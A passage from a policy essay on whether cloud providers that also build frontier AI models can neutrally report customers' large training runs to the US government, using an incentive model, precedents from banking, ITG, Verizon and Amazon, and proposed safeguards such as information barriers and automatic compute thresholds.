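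- Completeness: the provider reports every run the rule covers, including those of customers it would hate to lose.
- Accuracy: the report is true, and where the provider has estimated a figure, it explains how.
- One standard for all customers: the provider asks the same questions at the same stage, and settles doubts the same way, whether the customer is a competitor, a partner or neither.
- One standard for customers and itself: the provider's own training runs get the same scrutiny.
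- No competitive use: the provider does not use what it learns to compete with the customer.

A provider can apply one standard without treating every customer identically. Identity checks under the 2024 proposal would be "risk-based", so a provider could check an unknown shell company more closely than a university. But it could not treat competition with Gemini as a risk factor.

The ban on competitive use also needs a boundary, because a cloud provider has to use its customers' bookings to plan its data centers. Using the same bookings to choose a launch date for Gemini would clearly break the ban. It is less clear whether Google would break it by improving a TPU after seeing how a rival's model runs on it, since the improvement helps every TPU customer as well as Gemini. A reasonable test is whether the provider would have made the same decision if it did not sell AI models.

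Neutrality is different from independence, which means having no stake in the outcome. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which proposes private bodies to oversee AI developers, addresses independence. These bodies would probably hire from the AI industry, and their staff might still have money in the companies they oversee. The paper's remedies include making staff sell such holdings and keeping recent industry employees off the boards. This could work for a small organization set up for the purpose, but Google is unlikely to sell its AI business to become a better reporting agent. So the practical question is whether a firm with a stake can still behave neutrally.

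Neutrality also requires more than filing truthful reports. The 2024 proposal handles truthfulness fairly well. The provider must certify each report, and the Bureau of Industry and Security noted that knowingly lying to a federal agency can bring up to five years in prison under a separate law. Suppose, though, that Google asks a rival in Paris about its training plans on the day the rival signs a contract, but waits two months to ask a partner in Toronto the same questions. Both reports may be true, but Google has applied two standards. Google could also file a completely accurate report on the Paris laboratory and send a copy to its Gemini team.

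### The case for using cloud providers

In the scheme that Egan and Heim proposed in 2023, oversight would work roughly like this:

1. The government, with advice from industry, sets a threshold in total operations.
2. The provider adds up each large customer's chip-hours, with warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold.
3. Before a customer crosses the threshold, the provider identifies the company, its directors and its owners, checks them against government registries, and asks what the computing is for.
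4. The provider then watches for use that does not fit the answer, such as training by a customer that said it would only run a finished model.
5. It reports customers that match a "high-risk" profile set by the government, and keeps records on the others, including any it turned away.
6. A customer that reaches the threshold without going through the checks loses access.

This is attractive because it adds very little work for the provider, which already counts chip-hours and negotiates contracts with customers of this size.

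Egan and Heim's scheme would send the government fewer reports than the 2024 proposal, which covers every foreign customer training a large enough model, but it leaves more to the provider's judgment. Their suggested risk factors include unclear funding, strong ties to a country of concern, and requests for "significantly more compute power than is typically used" for leading models. Such a request is a sensible warning sign, but any ambitious competitor might also make one.

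Heim and colleagues give providers four roles. As securers, they protect customers' models from theft. As record keepers, they store information about how much computing power each customer used. As verifiers, they compare what a customer has declared with their own measurements. As enforcers, they can refuse, limit or slow a customer's access. Heim and colleagues treat reporting to the government as a separate duty that builds on these roles.

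The proposal to use cloud providers as reporting agents relies on their position in the supply chain. Large clusters are easy to detect, their output is measurable, and their owner can deny a customer access. Each provider also tends to serve several AI companies, so a regulator can reach many developers through a few firms. The proposal would also count a company's internal use of its own chips.

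Heim and colleagues expected only a limited effect on competition and left a full analysis of it to others. They discuss collusion more than any other conflict of interest. A provider and a developer that are the same firm or close partners both gain from fast progress, so they have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". Heim and colleagues also mention industries that restrict how a platform's owner may do business on it, which is closer to the problem of a provider that competes with its customers.

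A different objection is that the cloud may be losing its importance as a place to control AI. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments could regulate AI models in use, cites Alexander's argument that capable open-weight models make this kind of control partly obsolete. Anyone can download such a model and run it without going through one of a few large clouds. This is a good reason to doubt that cloud providers can oversee how people use AI, but it is a weaker objection to reports on training, because someone still has to train the open-weight model, and training a large one still requires a large cluster.

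### The case against a rival

The argument against giving this job to a competitor has four premises:

- The provider gains or loses from what happens to the customer.
- The size of this stake differs from one customer to another.
- The rule leaves the provider some discretion.
- The government cannot easily check how the provider uses it.

A provider's reports will partly reflect its interests instead of the risks of the models if it has a larger stake in some customers than in others, has discretion over what it reports, faces weak government checks, and follows its interests at least some of the time. All of these conditions are necessary. A provider with the same stake in every customer might report too little, but it would do so for everyone. If it had no discretion, its stake could not affect a lawful report, and if the checks were good, the government would soon notice a bias.

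The first premise is hard to deny. FTC staff found that one cloud company had written that its partner "continues to feel competitive threat from" the cloud company.

The best reply is that people within a large company have different incentives. A compliance lawyer at Google gets no bonus when a Paris laboratory misses its launch date, but is in serious trouble if a report turns out to be false. This is a real protection, but it depends on how separate the company's departments are. At least one cloud company in the FTC's study claimed publicly that different teams handled the decision to invest in its AI partner and the negotiation of the partner's cloud spending. Internal documents suggested that several companies in the study may have seen the investment and the spending as linked.

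Google's stake also differs between customers. A laboratory that sells a general-purpose chatbot competes with Gemini, while a drug company that trains a large model of proteins does not. A defender of the 2024 proposal could answer that this makes no difference as long as the penalty for not reporting outweighs Google's stake in every case.

### A simple model of the decision

Suppose a provider is deciding whether to report a run that the rule covers, and cares only about money. The model needs five quantities:

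- p, the chance that the government catches a provider that fails to report;
- F, the fine;
- q, the chance that a report halts the run;
- G, the provider's gain from a rival's delay;
- R, the revenue the provider loses if the run halts.

If the provider stays silent, it expects to lose pF. If it reports, it expects to gain qG and lose qR. It therefore reports if:

pF + qG > qR

In this invented example, p is 0.1, the fine F is $400 million, q is 0.5 and the lost revenue R is $200 million. The fine is set at twice the lost revenue to match the maximum civil penalty for a large contract in the 2024 proposal. The right-hand side is then $100 million.

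For a customer that competes only slightly with the provider, G might be $50 million:

0.1 × 400 + 0.5 × 50 = $65 million, so the provider stays silent.

For a closer rival, G might be $150 million:

0.1 × 400 + 0.5 × 150 = $115 million, so the provider reports.

The dividing line is a G of $120 million. Even if the two runs are identical and the provider never lies, the government learns only about the closer rival.

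The provider has a reason to protect its customer, because the customer brings in revenue, and a reason to report it, because the two compete. If the provider did not compete with anyone, G would be zero and it would report neither run. So in this example competition makes the reports more complete but less fair.

Better enforcement would remove the difference. If the chance of being caught rises above 25 percent, the expected fine exceeds $100 million, and the provider reports both customers. More generally, when the fine is twice the lost revenue, a provider with nothing to gain from a delay reports only if p is more than half of q.

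This makes q very important, and 0.5 is probably much too high for the 2024 proposal, because a training report would not have stopped a run by itself. Heim and colleagues noted that no explicit authority required a provider to stop a foreign customer from training a model that might be misused later. If q is 0.05, reporting costs the provider at most $10 million in expected revenue, which is less than the expected fine of $40 million, so it reports everyone.

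The remote access rule is different because a provider that finds that a customer is covered may have to stop serving it until a license arrives. If q is 1 and the other figures stay the same, the provider acts only against a rival whose delay is worth more than $160 million. The model therefore predicts more bias when a provider's finding can cut off a customer's chips than when it only produces a report.

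The lost revenue may also be smaller than the contract's value, because the provider can reuse the chips once a run is halted. One cloud company in the FTC's study reasoned that if its AI partner ran out of money, it could resell the capacity or use it internally. Suppose chips are scarce and the provider can recover all but $60 million of the $200 million. With q back at 0.5, the right-hand side falls to $30 million, which is less than the expected fine, so the provider reports both customers.

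But a shortage also makes unnecessary reports more attractive. If the rule does not cover a run, the provider faces no fine for silence and gains from reporting whenever G exceeds R. It has no reason to report either customer unnecessarily when R is $200 million, but when R is $60 million it has a reason to report the closer rival, though not the other customer. The size of q affects how much the provider gains, but not which customer it would report.

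The model leaves out reputation, which a provider would probably mention first. Large developers rent from several clouds and might leave one that used reports to hurt its competitors. But customers could not see the training reports and might learn only that the provider had reported them, so they would have trouble telling a fair provider from an unfair one. A provider that wants to please its customers may therefore report as little as possible, which is no more neutral than reporting only its rivals.

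A public promise of neutrality might help, but a company can break it when circumstances change. Heim and colleagues recall Microsoft's 2017 proposal that technology companies become a "Digital Switzerland" and refuse to side with any government in a cyberattack. In 2022, Microsoft helped defend Ukraine's government networks against Russia. Most people would think that was the right choice, but it shows a company can have good reasons to abandon neutrality.

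### Discretion and numerical triggers

A numerical trigger removes much of the provider's discretion. Under the remote access rule, 325 Ironwood chips are below the threshold and 326 are above it, so Google cannot honestly count a rival's chips differently. The 10^26 figure is almost as clear once a run has finished, provided everyone counts the same way.

A provider cannot determine from numbers alone who controls a customer or what a model will be able to do. Under the 2024 proposal, it would also have to judge whether a transaction "could result" in a covered model and whether it has a reasonable belief about who the customer is.

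Some proposals would add to this discretion. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests that cloud providers track very large amounts of computing used to run models, and report them to regulators unless the use was authorized or the user was "a trusted party". If the provider decides who counts as trusted, it will probably trust its own laboratory more readily than a competitor's.

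Neutrality can also conflict with privacy. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, instead of sending the government all their measurements. This would spare most customers from routine disclosure, but it would also give the provider a lot of room to favor some of them, which it would mostly lack if it reported every run above a certain size. I expect privacy to matter more when the provider is independent, but automatic reporting looks safer when it competes with its customers.

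A provider can also use its discretion to delay a customer without filing anything, for example by blocking the customer's account while identity checks are pending. Under the 2024 proposal, the provider would have to offer some redress to legitimate customers who failed the checks, but it would design that process itself. A laboratory that thought Google was delaying it unfairly would therefore have to complain to Google first.

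### What the government can check

Egan and Heim acknowledged that providers would understand the technology much better than a new regulator, which might struggle to spot a provider breaking the rules. They also warned of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

However, the government would not depend entirely on the provider. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that the largest data centers cannot be hidden because they use so much power and take up so much space. Regulators can track them through the electricity grid and satellite images. It also recommends that owners register large clusters.

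This would make it hard for Google to hide a cluster, but a satellite image of a data center does not show whether the chips inside are training Gemini or a customer's model. To check a training report, the government needs to know who was using the chips and for what.

It may get some of this from the developer. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Paris laboratory's training run was about 20 times that size, so European regulators might know about it whether or not Google reported it. If they shared what they knew with the Commerce Department, it could ask why it had received no report.

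Developers also tend to announce their models. If a well-known laboratory releases a large model and has publicly thanked Google for the chips, an official can look for the matching report. For such customers, the chance of catching an omission may be well above the 10 percent in the example. It is probably lower for a company that trains a model only for its own use.

Under the 2024 proposal, anyone who learned of a possible violation, including a customer or a Google employee, could also notify Commerce.

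These checks are better at finding missing reports than unequal treatment. A missing report leaves a noticeable gap, but if a provider questions one customer in March and another in May, both files will be complete. An official would have to compare how the provider handled several customers to find the difference. And if a Gemini manager learns a rival's expected completion date from a training report and moves a launch forward by a week, there may be no record connecting the report to the new launch date.

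The last premise is therefore partly true. The government can check completeness reasonably well for famous developers, but would find it much harder to check for unequal treatment or competitive use.

### A part-owned rival

Suppose the provider owns 10 percent of the closer rival from the example, and a halted run would reduce the rival's value by $1 billion. The provider would lose $100 million on its shares, so its net gain from the delay would fall from $150 million to $50 million. It would then stay silent, as it did about the customer that hardly competed with it.

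The provider's stake in its customer has offset most of their rivalry, but it has made the provider lenient rather than neutral, so its reports are less complete. An outsider would also find it hard to predict whether the provider would act as an owner or as a competitor. Google would be in this position with Anthropic if the reports ever covered American customers.

Under the definition, the provider can keep its shares in a rival as long as it reports that rival whenever it would have reported any other customer. Disclosing the stake would help an official decide which reports to examine, but the provider could still treat the rival unequally.

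### A customer just below the threshold

Suppose a laboratory's chip-hours come to 9.5 × 10^25 operations if the provider assumes 40 percent utilization. At 45 percent, the total is about 1.07 × 10^26, over the threshold. Both assumptions are reasonable, so a provider could choose the one that gave the result it wanted and still defend its estimate as accurate.

It also matters whether the provider counts all the computing used to develop a model or only the final training run. Egan and Heim point out that development can take two to four times as much computing as the final run, because developers experiment and make changes along the way. A laboratory billed for 1.2 × 10^26 operations may have used only 3 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^25 for that run.

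A neutral provider would choose its method before it knew whose run it would assess, use measurements where it had them, and apply the same method to every customer. It would not report a rival at 95 percent of the threshold "to be safe" unless it reported every customer at that level, which its duty of confidentiality may prevent.

Egan and Heim expected such cases to be rare. Leading models need so much more computing than ordinary ones that they thought most customers would fall either far below the threshold or clearly above it. That seems right for a threshold nobody is trying to avoid, but a reporting duty gives a developer that wants to keep its plans from Google a reason to stop at 9.5 × 10^25.

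### The provider's own run

The 2024 proposal does not cover Gemini's training, so Google could report the Paris laboratory's training run, leave an identical run of its own unreported, and still comply. It would then be applying different standards to its customers and itself.

One objection is that this asks too much of a reporting agent, whose job is to report on others. A bank does not file reports on itself as a customer, and the government can regulate Google separately as a developer. Executive Order 14110 did this by requiring developers to report the results of certain safety tests, which a provider would not have had to report about a customer.

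I think this objection is correct but incomplete. The condition requires only that someone give Gemini's runs equivalent scrutiny, not that Google fill in the same form for Gemini. But that federal duty ended with the order, so reviving the customer reports alone would not meet the condition.

A shared standard would also affect how Google interpreted the rule. If it had to apply its reading of "could result" to Gemini, a very broad reading would create work for its own engineers as well as a rival's. Egan and Heim thought that extending their scheme to in-house computing would probably require new presidential authority. Even with that authority, Google would be reporting on itself, and no separate provider would check its figures.

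### A cloud without a frontier model

A cloud company that does not develop leading AI models would avoid some of these problems, because it would have no large runs of its own to leave out and no competing model whose launch it could time around a customer's.

However, it would not necessarily report more. Its G is zero, so with the original figures it reports no one, which treats its customers equally but fails on completeness.

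A smaller cloud may also depend on one developer for much of its revenue, say half. The cloud would then have a stake in that developer's success and perhaps in the failure of the developer's competitors. It could be slow to report its main customer and quick to question a smaller one. It might also tell its main customer what it learned about the others, although its contracts would probably forbid this.

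There may not be many suitable candidates either, since all three cloud companies in the FTC's study develop AI models themselves.

For most of the conditions, whether a competitor or an independent cloud is the better choice depends on enforcement. If the government rarely catches omissions, a competitor may report some runs that an independent cloud would not. If it catches them often, both have a reason to report, and the independent cloud is better because it cannot use the information to sell a model of its own. Larger fines for missing reports would not remove that advantage, because a competitor can report every run on time and still use what it has learned.

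## What happened in other industries where a rival held the data or made the reports

Under the 2024 proposal, a cloud provider would both report on its customers to the government and compete with them. Banks have long reported on their customers but seldom compete with them. Other firms have competed with businesses whose confidential data they held, but did not have to report those businesses to the government. Evidence about how a cloud provider might behave therefore has to come from separate cases. The four cases here are American banks, a share-trading venue, a telephone company and Amazon's marketplace.

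### Banks and the incentive to report too much

American banks file two main kinds of report. The first is automatic and covers cash transactions above $10,000. The second, the suspicious activity report, dates from 1996 and depends on the bank's judgment. The government left "suspicious" vague so that criminals could not learn exactly what to avoid. Banks send these reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which passes them to investigators.

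Before 1985 few banks filed the reports they were required to file. By the early 2000s regulators were punishing missing reports with penalties in the tens of millions of dollars, and banks were filing too many. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, built an economic model to explain why. In the model, a bank checks each transfer and gets an imperfect signal of whether it is money laundering. The bank cannot fit everything it knows into a short report, so the government learns only whether the bank reported the transfer. The government fines the bank for failing to report laundering, but never for reporting an innocent customer.

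The bank therefore reports a transfer if:

chance that it is laundering × chance that the government uncovers it × fine > cost of reporting

Suppose that 1,000 of a bank's 100,000 transfers are laundering. The bank's checks flag 90 percent of those and, by mistake, 10 percent of the innocent ones. A report costs $100 and the fine is $10 million. These figures are invented, but they fit the model:

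| | Transfers | Of which laundering | Expected fine for silence if the government uncovers 1 in 200 unreported cases | The same, if it uncovers 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,800 | 900 (1 in 12) | $4,167 | $8,333 |
| Not flagged | 89,200 | 100 (1 in 892) | $56 | $112 |

At first the bank reports only the flagged transfers, and one report in 12 concerns real laundering. If the government doubles its investigations of unreported transfers, failing to report an unflagged transfer costs the bank more than reporting it, so the bank reports all 100,000 transfers. Now only one report in 100 concerns laundering, and investigators know no more than they would without the reports. A fine above about $17.8 million would have had the same effect without extra investigations.

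Takáts calls this "crying wolf". It leads to the odd conclusion that fines on banks should fall as a crime becomes more harmful, because the government will already be investigating it harder. Takáts also suggests charging banks a fee for each report and guaranteeing a period without fines to banks with a good reporting record.

The American figures fit this account. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network's own fines for missing reports rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of suspicious activity reports filed by banks and other deposit-taking institutions grew by an average of about 20,400 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 44,500 a year between 2001 and 2004. But prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. The agency complained of "defensive filing", in which institutions file reports "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction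 identified is suspicious".

This is only suggestive, because the number of prosecutions depends on much besides the quality of banks' reports. There is also some evidence against Takáts's model. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks' reports before and after inspections and found that inspections led banks to report more, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. One possible reason is that an inspector can examine how a bank makes its decisions, while a fine in Takáts's model punishes the bank only for a case it missed.

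American law protects a bank from civil liability for filing a suspicious activity report and forbids the bank to tell the customer about it. Both rules make sense, because a bank that feared lawsuits would report less and a criminal who learned of a report could move the money. But an innocent customer will rarely find out about an unnecessary report, and has little recourse after finding out. Takáts mentions one mistaken report that became public, about Bob Dole, the former Senate majority leader.

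The 2024 proposal had a similar imbalance, because it penalized missing reports but not accurate reports that nobody needed. Competition would make this worse. If the reporting firm in the example expected to gain $50 from a rival's trouble, reporting one of the rival's unflagged transfers would cost it only $50 on balance, less than the $56 it risks by not reporting. It would then report unflagged transfers only when they were the rival's.

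### A trading venue that used its customers' orders

ITG, an American broker, ran a dark pool called POSIT, a trading venue that did not display customers' orders. Large investors use dark pools because other traders who see a big order can move the price against them. ITG advertised itself as an "agency-only" broker, meaning one that trades for its customers and not for itself.

In April 2010 ITG secretly began trading for itself through a desk called Project Omega. The SEC (2015) described what happened in a settlement order, and ITG admitted the facts. Until December 2010, Omega's software read a live feed of orders that other brokers had given to ITG. The feed identified the customer, the share, the quantity and whether the customer was buying or selling. No other user of POSIT could see it. The SEC gave an example of how Omega used the feed:

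1. Omega sees that a broker wants to buy a share. The best price offered by buyers is $10.00, and the best price asked by sellers is $10.02.
2. Omega buys the share on a public market for $10.00.
3. ITG's software sends the broker's order to POSIT.
4. Omega sells the share to the broker for $10.02 and keeps the two cents.

Omega's staff also worked with colleagues elsewhere in ITG to make sure the chosen brokers' orders would accept the less favorable price. In a second strategy, Omega used a live feed of customers' completed trades in other dark pools. Omega traded about 1.3 billion shares in all, including 262 million with POSIT customers who did not know whom they were trading with. Its revenue was only about $2.1 million.

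ITG had an information barrier on paper. Its compliance department wrote to the executive in charge of Omega in April and June 2010 that the desk must not have access to information about customers' orders. The desk's programmers got a separate office, but the executive kept his old one and remained responsible for POSIT and for the software that handled customers' orders. The junior employee who supervised Omega's trading still spent at least three quarters of his time on his previous job, which included answering customers' questions about that software. Across the firm, at least 140 employees, including at least three hourly interns, had access to POSIT customers' confidential trading information.

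ITG discovered the misuse partly by accident in late 2010, when its chief executive asked two colleagues to find out how Omega worked for a presentation to the board. The executive running Omega then admitted that it was using customers' orders. He had previously misled the compliance department about this. ITG reprimanded him and suspended the desk, but let the desk restart before the end of December without the direct feed of orders. He stayed in charge, and his team could still see customers' identities. ITG closed the desk and dismissed him in July 2011, without having told its customers or the SEC about Omega.

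American rules require a venue like POSIT to have "adequate safeguards and procedures" for confidential trading information, including limiting access to the employees who operate the venue or are responsible for its compliance. This is stricter than a ban on misuse, because a venue can break the rule by giving the wrong people access, even if they never exploit it. ITG had also failed to give the SEC at least 20 days' notice of a material change to how POSIT operated.

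ITG paid an $18 million penalty, gave up the $2,081,304 in revenue and paid $256,532 in interest. The penalty was nearly nine times what Omega had brought in, which should deter a firm that expects to be caught. But the SEC issued the order four years after the desk closed, and did not say in the order how it had learned of the desk.

### A telephone company and its departing customers

When Americans change telephone companies, they can keep their numbers. The new company sends a request to the old one, which has to transfer the number. The old company also learns from the request that it is about to lose a customer.

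While the transfers were still pending, Verizon used these warnings to contact customers who were leaving for cable companies and offer them incentives to stay. Three of the cable companies, Bright House, Comcast and Time Warner Cable, complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which ordered Verizon to stop in 2008. Verizon challenged the order in the federal appeals court in Washington and lost (*Verizon California, Inc. v. FCC*, D.C. Circuit, 2009).

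The court decided the case under section 222(b) of the telecommunications statute. A carrier that receives another carrier's proprietary information in order to provide a telecommunications service may use it only for that purpose, and "shall not use such information for its own marketing efforts". Verizon already had its customers' names and numbers, but the court agreed with the FCC that the protected information was the fact that a rival had just won a customer. The rival had disclosed this only because it needed Verizon to transfer the number.

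Verizon argued that the ban covered only information a carrier received to provide its own service. The court acknowledged that this was "the first reading that comes to mind", but it deferred to the FCC's broader reading under the *Chevron* doctrine, which required courts to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024, so a court interpreting a similarly vague ban today might side with the company.

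Verizon also had a respectable argument that its offers were good for consumers. According to a study it submitted, the program would be worth $75 million to $79 million to telephone customers over five years. The FCC was more concerned with what it called the "two-masters problem", the conflict of interest a company has when it must carry out a transfer while trying to prevent it. The FCC wanted Verizon to have a clear incentive to complete the transfer promptly and well. Both sides accepted that Verizon did not make a practice of delaying transfers to gain time for its offers, but there was evidence that combining the two activities had caused unnecessary errors.

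That evidence suggests that a conflict of interest can make a reporting agent's work worse even without deliberate sabotage. The order only barred Verizon from using the transfer request to try to keep a customer while the transfer was pending. It did not address Verizon's attempts to win customers back afterward.

### Amazon and its sellers' data

Amazon runs an online marketplace for independent sellers and also sells goods there itself, often in competition with them. Because it runs the marketplace, it can see each seller's sales, transaction prices, shipments and refunds, and the number of visits to each offer. In July 2019 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, opened a formal investigation into whether Amazon's retail business used this information to compete with the sellers. The Commission brought charges on 10 November 2020.

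Most of Amazon's alleged use of sellers' data was automated. *Case AT.40462* (2022), the European Commission decision that ended the investigation, describes software that used the data to choose which products Amazon should start or stop selling, set its prices and plan its stock. The Commission was also concerned that Amazon used the data to find sellers and manufacturers it could invite to supply it directly. The software typically worked with combined figures, but Amazon could combine them at whatever level it needed, down to a single product, while each seller could see only its own data.

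Amazon had an internal policy that employees should use confidential information only as far as their jobs required and share it only with colleagues who needed it. But every employee in its retail and marketplace businesses technically had access to the central system with individual sellers' data. This raises doubt about whether the need-to-know clause in the 2024 proposal would work in practice.

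The Commission was also concerned that Amazon might not judge itself by the standard it applied to other sellers. Amazon's software chose one offer to feature on each product page, partly based on sellers' performance. Until 2020, the software gave Amazon's own offers, which customers normally could not rate, a perfect score on one measure. When a technical error let customers rate Amazon in thousands of transactions, it typically scored below 100 percent, and independent sellers who shipped their own goods often scored higher.

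Amazon disagreed with the Commission's preliminary conclusions but offered commitments in July 2022. The Commission made a revised version of them binding on 20 December 2022 and closed the case without deciding whether Amazon had broken the law. The allegation about sellers' data is therefore unproven, unlike the facts ITG admitted.

Under the commitments, Amazon may not use non-public seller data for retail operations that compete with those sellers. The ban covers use by software and by employees, even if the data is combined or anonymized. When the Commission asked for comments, some respondents wanted access controls or technical separation of the data. The Commission did not require separation, but it got Amazon to accept a stronger duty to monitor and audit its retail business's access. An independent trustee monitors compliance and accepts complaints from sellers. The data commitment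 lasts until about mid-2028.

Each day that Amazon broke its commitments would cost it 5 percent of its average daily turnover. The Commission could also fine it up to 10 percent of its annual turnover without first proving an infringement of competition law, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Amazon commitments over data and Prime* (2023). Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, accepted a similar commitment on sellers' data in November 2023, according to its *Investigation into Amazon's Marketplace*.

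The EU's Digital Markets Act, a 2022 law that regulates the largest online platforms, also bans this use of business customers' data. Amazon's *DMA Compliance Report* (2026) describes how the company tries to comply. Amazon says it audits new systems and proposed system changes to keep sellers' non-public data out of its automated retail decisions. It also retrains employees every year and monitors the routes by which retail staff could reach the data. Twice a year it reports on the earlier commitments to the trustee, who also carries out independent checks. Outsiders can't easily tell how well the ban works, because the report is Amazon's account of its own conduct and the trustee's findings do not appear to be public.

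### How well the cases fit cloud computing

Amazon's marketplace has so many sellers that its retail business needs software to make much use of their data. Google has nearly 100 TPU customers, and only a few of them train very large models, so one analyst could follow the most important ones by hand. Checking automated systems for forbidden data is a large part of Amazon's compliance work, but it would do little to stop such an analyst. With so few customers, though, an auditor could review each time someone at Google opened a large customer's records, which would be impractical for Amazon's marketplace.

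Google also has so few TPU customers that Commerce could probably read a report on every one without missing the important ones. Over-reporting would mainly harm the customers, who would have to give Google plans and security details that the government did not need. Takáts's concern applies better to the identification program, which would cover every foreign customer of every American cloud provider.

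Information about a training run also stays useful for longer than most of what ITG saw. Omega's information was useful only briefly and earned it a fraction of a cent per share on average, so it needed a continuous feed. A Gemini manager who learns in April that a laboratory in Paris will finish training in June can use that information for months after seeing it once. Occasional failures of an information barrier would have cost ITG's customers a little money, but a single failure at Google could reveal the timing of a laboratory's most important product.

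The cable companies could learn about Verizon's offers from their new customers. ITG's customers saw only ordinary trades, and Amazon's sellers could not see what its software did with their data. A laboratory renting TPUs would have much the same difficulty detecting misuse as ITG's customers and Amazon's sellers, because an earlier Gemini launch has many possible explanations. The clearest evidence about ITG and Amazon came from inside those companies. ITG's trades at least left a record that investigators could later count, but a decision about a launch date might not.

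Customers can punish misuse by leaving, but only if they learn about it. POSIT's customers could have sent their orders elsewhere, but they did not know about Omega. Amazon's sellers had less choice, because the Commission estimated that Amazon had held at least 60 percent of the market for marketplace services in Germany, France and Spain since 2019. The largest TPU customers have more bargaining power than a small shop on Amazon and can demand confidentiality terms before they sign. But leaving after they sign can be very expensive, as it would be for Anthropic.

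### Which failures the record supports

The evidence is strongest that firms used the data they held to compete. ITG admitted doing so, Verizon lost in court over it, and the European Commission considered the evidence against Amazon strong enough to bring charges. Both ITG and Amazon had internal policies on confidential information, yet both gave access to people who did not need it. These cases are well known because something went wrong, so we cannot infer from them how often firms in this position misuse data. They still give reason to doubt that an internal policy is sufficient protection.

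Some evidence also shows over-reporting, but it is weaker and comes from banks that feared fines, not from firms trying to hurt competitors. Banks have also under-reported, as they did before 1985. How much a firm reports seems to depend heavily on how the government enforces the duty to report.

None of the four cases involves a firm that reported a rival to the government to harm that rival. This is only slightly reassuring, because ITG, Verizon and Amazon were not reporting agents, and banks rarely compete with the customers they report. Bank reports are also secret, so a malicious one would be hard to discover. The concern that Google might maliciously report a laboratory in Paris is therefore based on Google's incentives, not on precedent. The four cases give the laboratory more reason to worry about who inside Google would read the report.

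## Designs that rely less on the provider's good faith

Under the 2024 proposal, Google would have decided which competitors' training runs to report and which of its employees saw the reports. Seven designs would give Google less discretion over these decisions. None meets all five conditions of neutrality by itself, but a government could combine most of them.

### An information barrier

An information barrier would separate the people who handle reports from the people who build Gemini. It could work like this:

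1. A customer that books enough chips sends its training plans and security history to a small compliance unit, through a system that no other Google staff can open.
2. The unit files the report with Commerce.
3. The same restriction covers the billing and monitoring records of the largest customers. Staff who plan data centers see regional totals without names.
4. The system logs every time someone opens a record, and an outside auditor reads the logs and questions the staff.
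5. Anyone who leaves the unit waits a fixed period before joining the Gemini team.

A barrier that covered only the reports would achieve little, because a Gemini manager could still look up the booking of 22,000 chips. The waiting period also has to be long, perhaps a year, because a laboratory's plans stay useful to a competitor for months.

Some of this exists already. Heim and colleagues found that providers typically audit which employees access customer data, when, and with what authorization. Amazon accepted monitoring by an independent trustee for its marketplace data. The cost is also modest. The estimates Commerce published with its 2024 proposal put a lawyer's time at $157 an hour, including benefits and overhead (Federal Register 2024). At that rate, ten full-time lawyers would cost Google about $3 million a year, compared with the roughly $60 million a customer pays for a single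 run of 2 × 10^26 operations at $2 per chip-hour.

The barrier mainly addresses competitive use. The compliance unit still works for Google and decides what to report, and Gemini's own runs stay outside the system. The barrier also has a gap at the top of the company, because whoever divides scarce TPUs between Gemini and outside customers has to know what both want. Google could remove the names from customers' requests, but few customers ask for 22,000 chips at once, so a manager could probably guess who made such a request.

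### Automatic filing at a fixed number

Under the 2024 proposal, the provider would have had to judge whether a customer's plans were reportable. An automatic trigger would replace that judgment with arithmetic:

1. Commerce publishes a peak speed for each type of chip and one utilization rate, say 40 percent, for every customer.
2. The provider's billing system multiplies these by each account's chip-hours.
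3. When an account passes 10^26 operations within 12 months, the system sends Commerce the customer's name, the chip-hours and the dates. No employee approves the notice.

This design builds on Egan and Heim's idea of a threshold that providers calculate from billing data. It makes the reports more complete and applies one standard to all customers. Google could no longer choose between 40 and 45 percent utilization for a customer near the threshold.

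The trigger would catch many customers that are not training anything large, though. An Ironwood at 40 percent utilization performs about 5.8 × 10^22 operations a year:

10^26 ÷ (5.8 × 10^22) = about 1,720 chips

Any company that kept 1,720 Ironwood chips running for a year would trigger a notice, even if it used them only to answer customers' questions. The Commerce Department would therefore have to treat a notice as a reason to ask what the chips were for.

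The trigger would also miss some large runs. Suppose a laboratory trains for 20 days on 22,000 Ironwoods at each of three providers, one after another. Each provider counts about 7 × 10^25 operations and files no report, although the whole run comes to 2.1 × 10^26. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend that providers track the computing speed available to a customer as well as the total number of operations. A second trigger at a peak of 10^20 operations per second would catch this laboratory on its first day.

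A fixed computing threshold also goes out of date. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an expert panel revise it regularly. The panel could lower the threshold when a new model matched the best earlier models on a broad set of tests while using less computing.

Automatic filing costs very little because the billing system already holds the data, but it doesn't stop Google from using that data to compete with its customers.

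### Gemini's runs on the same form

Google could treat its own AI laboratory as a customer. The Gemini team would get an account, and Google would count its chip-hours with the same meter it uses for other customers. Google would report any run above the threshold to Commerce on the same form and by the same deadline. Egan and Heim thought this idea needed more research with providers.

The law would need a small change to make the duty depend on the use of chips instead of on a transaction, and to give it a legal basis other than emergency powers.

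Some questions on the form, such as the name of the beneficial owner, would be trivial for Google. But Google would also have to answer the questions about dates, weights and security breaches that it would otherwise ask only its customers, so it would find out how intrusive they are.

This design meets the requirement that a provider hold itself to the same standard as its customers, but nobody outside Google would check its figures.

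### Reports from the developer, with the provider's record as a check

A developer knows more about its training run than any cloud provider, so the government could ask the developer directly and use the provider's records to check the answer.

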